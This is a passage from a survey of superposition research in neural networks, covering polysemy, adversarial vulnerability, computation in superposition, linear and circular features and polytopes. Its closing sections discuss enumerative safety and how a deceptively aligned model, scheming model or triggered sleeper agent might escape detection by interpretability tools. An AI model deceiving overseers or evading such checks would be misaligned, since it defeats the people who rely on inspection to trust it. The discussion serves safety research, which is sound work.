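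Some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" may just detect the word "bank" rather than combine two unrelated ideas. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 such words in nine language models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared neuron activations within pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, and within pairs that used different words with the same meaning.

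In all nine models, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. The effect of the word was weaker in later layers, where a model has had more layers to determine the intended sense. Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at GPT-2 neurons that scored as polysemantic on a standard measure. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word.

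That figure is less damaging than it looks, because all the inputs contained words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for neurons that detect words, only 6.5% of the neurons marked as polysemantic in one GPT-2 layer changed category, and 10.4% on average across layers. They considered this a minimum, since they corrected for only the 50 clearest detectors of each word. Some neurons do seem polysemantic only because they detect a word with several meanings, but that can't explain a neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", or to both Korean text and academic citations.

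### The link to adversarial examples

The toy models also suggested that if superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. Researchers could test this without identifying individual neurons.

An attacker exploits interference by making many small changes at once. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 other features, increasing each of those features by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the first feature's output, before any correction from the bias.

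Elhage and colleagues measured the more than threefold rise in the toy models' vulnerability using attacks limited to a tenth of the average size of an input. They calculated the best attack for each feature directly, because gradient descent had worked poorly when the ReLUs output zero on most sparse inputs. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training toy models to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good theories that don't involve it.

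Later experiments with small classifiers strengthened the case that interference can be enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, in the networks from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the layer had a dimension for every class. When correlations in the data led separate networks to arrange their classes the same way, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%.

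In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues reported that adversarial training did not always reduce the effective number of features in larger networks. They tested several kinds of image classifier, including the standard network ResNet-18, on three sets of images. On simple tasks, networks with plenty of capacity became more robust and gained features, which the researchers called the abundance regime. On harder tasks, or with less capacity, networks lost features (the scarcity regime).

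Bereska and colleagues concluded that their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that robust networks always have fewer features, but the study's measure counts features without recording how much particular directions overlap. A network might add features and still become harder to attack if training moved the most exploitable directions further apart. Researchers could see the interference that an attack used in the small classifiers, but nobody has shown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary deep networks comes from interference.

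### Computing absolute values

A network that only stored features would be of little use, since each layer has to calculate something new from the previous one. To test whether a network could do this in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute absolute values. The inputs were between −1 and 1 when present, and the network was

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The target for each output was |xᵢ|. Unlike the main toy model, this one has separate weights for its two steps. The simplest method uses two neurons per feature:

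|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features by the simple method. Each neuron served one feature when features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, neurons served several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it could have handled separately. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several more. A researcher who checked only such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had a single meaning, as often happens with neurons in language models.

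Elhage and colleagues traced one way that features share neurons, which they called asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron takes feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passes its activation to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's activation is 2. A's output correctly receives 1, but B's output receives 4 when it should receive 0. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is 1/2, so B's output correctly receives 1 and A's receives only 0.25. Almost all the interference therefore falls on B. A second neuron responds to A and inhibits B's output strongly enough to make it negative, which the final ReLU turns into 0. This causes a problem only when A and B occur together, because the network may then lose B.

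The experiment shows that gradient descent can find ways to share neurons in a calculation, but the features overlap only in the hidden layer, because the 100 inputs arrive separately and the 100 outputs leave separately. In a deep network, a layer may receive features that already overlap and have to pass on its results in overlapping form. *Compressed Computation* (2025) calls the computation in the early toy models "largely trivial". It adds that a hidden layer narrower than the input makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from merely compressed computation, where a network fits many calculations into few neurons.

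### How much could a layer compute?

Later theorists studied a harder task, in which a network receives many features, each present or absent, and computes the AND of particular pairs, which is true when both features are present. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons than pairs.

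In the simplest version of their construction, each neuron sums a random selection of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose selections include both features i and j shows whether both are present.

Suppose a layer has 20,000 neurons and 1,000 input features, and each neuron includes each feature with a probability of 5%. There are 499,500 pairs of features, and on average 50 neurons include both members of a given pair. If features i and j are the only ones present, all the neurons that include both output 1, so their average output is 1. If i is present without j but alongside two unrelated features, about 5% of these neurons include each unrelated feature, so their average output is about 0.1. A cutoff of 0.5 gives the right answer in almost every such case. The layer computes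 about 25 ANDs per neuron, and no neuron is dedicated to a single AND. If many features were present at once, the accidental activations would add up and the method would fail.

When the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons the construction needs grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. For inputs that arrive separately, the theorem's formula contains the eighth power of a logarithm, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates this term alone to be about 25 billion for a million features. The result describes networks as they grow without limit and gives little guidance about a layer of practical size.

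Errors can also build up from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues addressed this by alternating layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors in the features. They argue, partly in sketch form, that a network could then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width n with a width that grows roughly as n^(2/3). This makes the idea of a small network simulating a larger one more precise, at least for sparse logical calculations.

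*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer may be able to store far more features than it could compute.

The argument is based on how much information it takes to specify the task. Suppose a network has to compute a million ANDs and output them in a particular order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so the weights have to contain about 18.5 million bits to specify the right one. A square table connecting n neurons to n others has n² weights, so with a single table and one bit per weight, n would have to be at least 4,300. By contrast, the number of dimensions needed just to store sparse features grows with the logarithm of the number of features,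 and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

This limit applies to a network design that must be able to carry out any task in the class, given the right weights. A particular task may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues' construction can use fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound without contradicting it because its task, "compute every pair", takes only a few words to specify. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to their limit when no more than two features are present at once.

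### A trained example that failed

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have trained a network that computes in superposition. It had 50 neurons and had to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. They compared its loss with that of a simple solution that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. When an input is present, its value is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. The simple solution ignores half the inputs, so its average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better on sparse inputs, so it appeared to be computing more than 50 functions with its 50 neurons.

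Stefan Heimersheim, one of the researchers on that study, later helped to find another explanation. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, noticed that the network also copied its inputs directly to its outputs through a fixed random table of weights, which mixed them slightly. The neurons therefore had to correct the mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target was

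y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of small numbers that describes the mixing.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network that had learned with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without M, so the mixing had not just helped the network train. The advantage grew as they increased the size of M from zero, up to a point. The neurons also read and wrote mostly along about 50 directions that M determined. This suggests that the network was improving its score by correcting the mixing, not by computing 100 ReLUs.

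The word "probably" in their title is fair. The solution they built by hand from M alone also beat the simple one, but did not match the trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that their curves come from single training runs. Even so, removing M is a direct test, and the original evidence failed it.

The survey also describes a 2026 follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained the network without mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others, but when they raised the errors to the fourth power, it handled all 100. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's pattern of activation to another input's neurons, the strongest output moved with it in every pair they tested. The network's loss was less than a twenty-fifth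 of the simple solution's, though its outputs were about 20% too small.

The choice of loss matters because ignoring an input causes a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones. An error of 1 counts as much as four errors of 1/2 under squared error, but as much as sixteen under a fourth-power loss. So training can produce genuine computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss as well as on sparsity. Language models are trained with neither loss, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they compute in superposition.

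The compound-word neurons may be the closest example of computation in superposition in a language model. Recognising "social security" requires an AND, since the current token must be "security" and the previous one "social", and the neurons that compute it also respond to other phrases. But the fact that an AND can be read from a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND readable, even without training. A random layer spreads each AND over many neurons, so it is more impressive that three were enough for "social security". A stronger test would be to change those three neurons' activations and check whether later layers respond as if the phrase had been added or removed.

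## Are directions the right things to look for?

Any test for superposition has to count features, so it depends on how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and had doubts about all of them.

The broadest definition makes any function of the input a feature. "Cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture, and separately trained networks tend to learn the same basic features. Another definition limits features to properties that people can understand, which would exclude anything a network discovers before people do, such as a chemical structure that helps AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, make its predictions. "Toy Models of Superposition" avoids both problems by defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. But this definition assumes that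 large networks give features their own neurons, and Lecomte and colleagues' work on features that share a neuron by chance suggests that even a network with more than enough neurons might not.

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons for expecting features to be directions. First, the obvious way for a neuron to detect a feature is to compare its input with a pattern of weights and respond more strongly to a better match, which gives the feature a direction and a strength. Second, the next layer can pick the feature out in one step, because each of its neurons starts by taking a weighted sum. Third, directions may help a network generalise, since what it learns about a direction applies to every input that extends along it. The researchers accepted that a network could use several layers to build and read nonlinear representations, but they expected these to be inefficient.

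These reasons cover two separate claims, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calls linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. The toy model's antipodal pairs satisfy only the first, because reading them well requires a ReLU. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said the literature contained at least three versions of it.

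### Regions instead of directions

In November 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture proposed a different unit of analysis, the polytope, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They argued that directions leave out the effect of activation functions. If features are directions, multiplying all the activations by three should make each feature stronger without changing its meaning. But suppose two later neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), where x is the activation along some direction. When x is 1, they output 1 and 0. When x is 3, they output 3 and 2, which is a different direction. In InceptionV1, scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

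Their alternative starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary and outputs zero on one side of it. With two inputs, two neurons divide a plane with two lines, usually into four regions, one for each combination of on and off. More neurons make more regions, and later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. These regions are called polytopes, the general name for shapes with flat sides.

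No neuron switches on or off within a polytope, so each of the network's outputs there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A polytope's "spline code" records which neurons are on, as a string of ones and zeros. Neighbouring polytopes have codes that differ in one digit, so the network usually treats inputs from them almost the same way. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes. The polytope description is exact for ReLU networks, but the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. To justify this complexity, the description had to predict things that directions did not, so Black and colleagues tested three predictions.

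"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that a direction with several meanings would overlap with several regions that each had one meaning. When the researchers grouped nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups had a single theme, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping activations by spline code also worked, for example putting "http" with "https". But they noted that small regions should have consistent meanings in any network that computes a fairly smooth function, so this is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. They also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 using a standard statistical method. On a strong version of their view, these directions might have changed meaning between regions, but most had a single meaning throughout.

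They also expected more boundaries between things the network has to tell apart. To test this, they counted the digits that differed between the spline codes of two images and divided by the distance between their activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between those of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

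The last prediction was that dense boundaries would mark where a direction stops having its usual meaning. Black and colleagues scaled an image's activations up and down while tracking the network's classification. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the original activations and zero. But when they scaled the activations up, the classification often changed where there were few boundaries. Dense boundaries therefore seemed to mark where a feature became too weak to keep its meaning, but not where it became too strong.

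They answered "we're not sure" when asked whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They had not found a way to use polytopes to divide a network into parts that can be understood separately, which is the main reason to look for features. The two views also overlap. They are identical inside a single polytope, and superposition relies on ReLU boundaries to remove interference between features.

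### The Othello test

The board game Othello, where a move can flip a whole line of the opponent's pieces, provided a clearer test of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue random games with legal moves, giving it only lists of moves and no board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a direction for each answer, had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for probes with a hidden ReLU layer.

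The model also used the information that the nonlinear probes found. When Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probes read a different board, the model made moves that were legal on the new board. It seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

Neel Nanda later heard that Martin Wattenberg and Chris Olah, who both worked on "Toy Models of Superposition", had disagreed about this result. Wattenberg, who had also worked on the Othello study, thought the representation really was nonlinear. Olah predicted that the model stored some other set of features linearly, and that the probe was calculating the board from them.

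Nanda reached the answer independently, in about 20 hours, and described it in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. On alternate moves, one neuron fired when a certain square was white and another was black. On the moves in between, it fired when the colours were reversed. The model plays both sides, so it had learned to represent each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

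This explains why the linear probes failed to identify a piece's colour. Let s be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The piece is black when s × t is +1. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of s and t, and no weighted sum matches the sign of their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden ReLU layer can calculate the product, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probes had done so.

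A linear probe trained only on black's moves, or only on white's, was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked fairly well on the other player's moves once Nanda flipped its answers. Reversing the activations along one square's direction made the model play as if the piece there had changed sides, though Nanda tried this on only a few examples and it needed some tuning. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then controlled the model accurately with simple vector arithmetic in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), changing the linear representation of the board worked about as well in a smaller model, with four layers and one attention head, as in one with eight of each.

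A risky prediction of the hypothesis had been confirmed. But Olah's prediction allowed the features to change, and Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on how the features are defined. If researchers could redefine features freely, they could reconcile the hypothesis with almost any result. In this case, however, the new features were simpler than the old ones, a neuron's behaviour had provided evidence for them, and changing them changed the model's moves. Nanda considered the result only "moderate evidence" about models in general, because Othello is far simpler than language.

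### Days of the week in a circle

Each of the Othello features needed only one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. For example, a location might split into latitude and longitude, and a dog's breed into a separate feature for each breed. A position on a circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, so when one is 1 the other must be 0, and rotating the circle doesn't change this.

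Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely they fit. They grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each one. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

To find out whether models use such circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama solved 29 of the 49 problems about days and 143 of the 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activations for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of those activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations with those for the other day. GPT-2 also had the circles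 but could hardly solve any of the problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues concluded that not every feature is one-dimensional, and they revised the superposition hypothesis to match. In their version, activations are still a sum of many sparse features, but a feature may occupy a small subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. The features are still nearly at right angles to one another.

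Olah replied in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" had confused two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Behaving linearly means that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah cared mainly about this second claim, and a feature that forms a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle has its own direction, which a linear probe can test for. Moving around the circle changes the meaning, while moving outwards changes the strength. If features did not add and scale in this way, Olah wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board". Olah also admitted that the team never published the appendix on multidimensional features promised in the 2022 paper.

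Engels and colleagues agreed that their circles are linear in the broader sense. The circles therefore refute the original hypothesis as it was worded, but the idea behind it only needs to be widened. Black and colleagues' experiments challenge the broader version more directly, because scaling activations changed their meaning. But the experiments scaled whole activation vectors, often far beyond their normal size, so a single feature might still behave linearly within its usual range.

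Multidimensional features make it harder to count features, and therefore harder to say what is in superposition. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane, they could be seven features sharing two dimensions, which is superposition, or one two-dimensional feature, which is not. Olah suggested that continuity could help decide. If the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes more sense to treat the circle as one feature. Engels and colleagues had some evidence for this, since phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday.

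More detailed tests, however, suggest that the circle does not represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined a weekday with a time. If the circle were continuous, a late-evening time should shift the day's position nearly halfway to the next day, or about 26 degrees. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

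When a sentence was undecided between two days, the activations usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the circle's centre, so the space between days did not represent uncertainty either. Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, so they described the days as seven spokes instead of a ring. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it moved the activations at a late layer, close to the output.

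These results favour counting the days as seven features. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work. They also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle in its calculations. Inferring a model's computations from the shape of its activations is therefore risky.

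### Is a network nothing but its features?

Even if many features are directions, a network may also do things that no list of features describes. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued this in a 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepted a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions. The strong version is that networks represent everything this way, so their computation consists entirely of operations on these directions. Researchers often also assumed that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Smith thought few people would explicitly defend the strong version and this assumption together, but that much of the field's work relied on both.

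One of Smith's objections was that the world may not divide neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Even if a network represents colours and shapes separately, as in Thorpe's compositional code, a sparse autoencoder with too many directions might learn a direction for each combination of colour and shape. This longer list of directions would explain less, because it would hide how the network combines colours and shapes.

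Some features may also make sense only as part of a computation. A program that repeats a step needs to count the repetitions, but the count may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has a feature that keeps a similar count, a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate that feature may never work out what it is for.

Smith's most far-reaching argument drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A system has tacit knowledge if it reliably acts on something that it doesn't store anywhere in particular. Smith's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program records its choice but may not represent the reason anywhere. Smith conceded that a language model probably doesn't contain a literal search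 like this, and used the example only to show that tacit knowledge is possible.

One reader replied that existing methods could not tell whether the strong hypothesis was false or was true but involved features people cannot understand. Smith answered that the two cases differ in principle, because a mechanism that clearly does something but doesn't break down into operations on directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. Smith cited the circles as evidence against the hypothesis's one-dimensional form, but warned that supporters could always defend the idea by defining "feature" more vaguely.

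Another reader asked whether MLP layers were already a counterexample, since they are nonlinear. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make them one, because the hypothesis is about how a network stores features, and a nonlinear layer can still take in directions and produce new ones. A different reply argued that we should expect directions when a layer has to combine features freely and also make a decision based on one of them, because the boundary between "yes" and "no" defines a direction.

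Smith later became more confident, writing in a review on LessWrong, where the post had appeared, that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith also made a new argument, that explaining how a model understands a concept by pointing to a feature for it only raises the question of how the feature understands the concept. Smith was less critical, though still sceptical, of a version of the view in which directions are the network's main internal format but need not mean anything to people. Smith thought that far fewer researchers held the strong view by then, and that many used sparse autoencoders to explore models without expecting to find the models' true variables.

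Smith still thought the argument about tacit knowledge was particularly important. After reading it, one commenter considered it more likely that AI agents represent their goals tacitly, which would make those goals much harder to find by looking for features.

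## Why did the authors tie superposition to AI safety?

Much of Elhage and colleagues' interest in superposition came from a plan for AI safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and the most promising way they could see was to list all of the model's features and reason about the whole list. Neel Nanda and others call this plan enumerative safety. Superposition makes such a list hard to obtain. The plan also has a problem if an AI system can have goals that no feature represents.

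### From "never" to a list of features

Behavioural tests cannot show that a model will never do something, because nobody can try every possible text. Elhage and colleagues proposed making claims about the model's parts instead. A network has a limited number of features, and a researcher who had identified them all could make statements about every feature. They considered this a significant step towards being able to say that certain types of circuit do not exist in a model. They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody has thought to test for, because a complete list of features would in a sense cover everything the network does.

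Without superposition, listing a model's features is fairly easy. If each neuron stands for one feature, listing the neurons lists the features. If the features are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons, a researcher can find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations and search what is left for the next, much as in the Gram–Schmidt process. With superposition, removing one feature's direction damages other features. For example, when five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, removing one feature's direction leaves a single dimension. Two of the other features then point one way and two point the other, so the features in each pair, which used to have different directions, now differ only in length.

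Elhage and colleagues called any method that produces the full list of a model's features a "solution to superposition". Researchers could train a model without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two approaches. By this definition, the problem would be solved even in a model full of superposition, as long as researchers had the list.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also treated listing the features as equivalent to "unfolding" the activations, which means converting the activations of a small layer into those of the larger imaginary network it simulates. The larger network has one neuron per feature, so anyone who can unfold the activations can read the list off its neurons. Conversely, a researcher who knows the feature directions can unfold the activations with compressed sensing, which finds the sparsest combination of those directions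 that adds up to the observed activations.

Suppose features A, B and C form a triangle in two dimensions, and the activations extend 0.8 in A's direction. A alone at 0.8 would produce these activations, but so would A at 0.9 with B and C at 0.1 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The sparsest answer is A alone, so the unfolded activations are 0.8, 0 and 0. If all three features were present at 0.8, the activations would be zero and the method would wrongly give zero for all three. The equivalence therefore holds only "with high probability", as the paper puts it, and depends on features being sparse.

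Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a complete list of a model's features would not be enough to show that the model is honest. They did not want to claim that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, because a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. It would need to do so to summarise a novel about a con artist, for example. Their example of a subtler claim is that all such features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". To check this, researchers would need to know the circuits as well as the features, and which circuits matter. Deciding which circuits matter is also difficult, because a model that honestly explains how a fraud works probably uses its deception features to write the answer. A ban on using them in any circuit that produces text would therefore be too strict.

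Elhage and colleagues also explained why a partial description would not be enough. The toy models often placed co-occurring features at right angles to each other, so researchers might understand a model fairly well on one narrow kind of text without solving superposition. But a claim about safety has to hold for everything the model might encounter, including text unlike its training data.

### Four other goals

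Elhage and colleagues named four more goals of interpretability researchers that either require solving superposition or are equivalent to solving it. The most basic is to break activation space into parts that can be understood separately. Another is to describe a particular set of activations in terms of pure features. In an image classifier, the activations for a dog's head might break down into features for a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout.

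The third goal is to understand weights, which earlier researchers could do in InceptionV1 only because many of its neurons had a single meaning.

The last goal is to make simple methods reliable. Someone worried about manipulation might record a model's activations on examples of deceptive behaviour, then check whether its activations on a new input point in a similar direction, usually by cosine similarity. With superposition, unrelated features can score above zero. Neighbouring features in a pentagon score 0.31, so a harmless feature next to "deception" would look somewhat deceptive. Unfolding gives each feature its own axis, so the similarity between different features falls to zero.

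This problem would be small in a wide layer if feature directions were random, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. But training doesn't place features at random, and a high score in a language model could mean that two features are related, often occur together, or merely ended up close to each other.

### Hubinger and worst-case transparency

The week after the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger recommended it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and called it "quite exciting". He wrote that the section on strategy echoed some of his own thinking, especially about universal quantification and unknown unknowns.

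Earlier that year, Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) had distinguished best-case from worst-case transparency. In the best case, researchers choose a piece of a model and work out what it does, while in the worst case they must answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. Most interpretability research was on best-case transparency.

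Hubinger thought that detecting deception required the second kind. A deceptively aligned model understands its training well enough to get through it by behaving well. It might misbehave only in situations that researchers cannot simulate, so testing might not reveal the problem. Understanding most of the model's parts might not help either, because the deception could be in the rest.

Enumerating features is one way to get worst-case transparency, but Hubinger did not expect it to be the easiest. He thought it might be better to train models to be transparent, using tools that stay accurate even when training rewards a model for doing well on them. He also anticipated two objections that critics later raised against enumeration: that deception might come from interactions between parts that researchers understood individually, and that a model with knowledge of their tools might evade them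 by seldom reasoning about deception.

### Would a complete list be enough?

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called enumerative safety "doomed from the start" in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie's main objection was that a single feature is neither safe nor dangerous. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous guns. Segerie compared features to atoms, since one can tell little from a molecule's atoms about whether the molecule is harmful.

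More worrying properties, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, may consist of ordinary features, including the date, the location and what users want. Removing these features would make the model less useful. A plan can also be partly outside the model. If a model looks up instructions in a book and follows them, its features may not explain what it will do.

The gun example is a weak objection to Elhage and colleagues, who already note in a footnote that the existence of a feature doesn't establish how a model behaves, and who responded by making claims about circuits. Charbel-Raphaël thought a later version of the plan, which Olah had expressed in terms of circuits, had the same weakness. The book of instructions example supports this view, because a circuit for following instructions can be harmless with one book and harmful with another.

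*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) went further into what an explanation could prove. It is a written dialogue from December 2023 between Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, and Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, moderated by Oliver Habryka. Greenblatt imagined that researchers had turned a whole model into a huge program with variables people could understand, and that the program responded as expected when someone changed them. Even then, he argued, they might not be able to rule out scheming that arose from unforeseen interactions between the program's parts, unless it had a very clean internal organisation, which he thought very unlikely.

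Greenblatt therefore doubted that mechanistic interpretability, even if it went well, would provide evidence stronger than ten to one against deceptive alignment. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's estimate of the chance that a model is deceptive from 20% to about 2.4%, which would be valuable but well short of "never".

The list would also be extremely long. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post, Greenblatt estimated that a good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Somebody would then have to combine the explanations of the parts into an understanding of the whole. AI systems might eventually do this work. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) raised the possibility of having large numbers of them inspect every direction found by a sparse autoencoder, but thought that using them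 to oversee other AI systems directly should have a higher priority.

### How would anyone know that nothing was missing?

Researchers often judge an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda was already fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it might have to meet a standard of about 99.9%.

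Greenblatt justified this high standard by estimating that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would fall to the level of the weaker GPT-3.5 if it lost about 2% of its performance. The percentage was measured from a baseline of simple statistics about which words tend to follow each other, which already predict text fairly well. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only things that weaker and safer models also do, and miss whatever made the newer model dangerous. Nanda found this compelling, but argued that the important differences between the two models were probably concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 doesn't, so an explanation could score below 98% and still include some of them. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but said that one couldn't tell from the score alone.

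Existing explanations fell far short of that standard. Nanda's best example concerned a single component of GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to copy earlier words. Researchers could account for 77% of its effect, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation. Nanda suspected that some of the shortfall came from the tests, because replacing one part of a network can disturb the others. Shlegeris saw no reason to rule out the simpler possibility that the explanation was wrong in some important way.

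Nanda also suggested that models might look so messy because of superposition, in which case better sparse autoencoders could make them much clearer. Shlegeris called this position coherent, but pointed out that the success of current work could not support it, so anyone who held it needed a separate argument that researchers would be able to overcome superposition. Shlegeris also said that evidence of a model's safety should get stronger as researchers explain more of its features, but that there is probably no point at which the evidence suddenly becomes sufficient.

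A high score can also be misleading because it applies only to the texts used to measure it. In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël gave the example of a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. He expected that a sparse autoencoder trained on texts without the trigger would not find a deception feature. The list of features could then account for the model's activations on every text researchers had tried and still omit the deception they were looking for.

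The list might also contain the wrong things. In a comment on the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq described an imaginary model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder applied to the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Given the right numbers, it would draw a unicorn even if it had never seen one. A complete list of animals would therefore explain little about how it draws.

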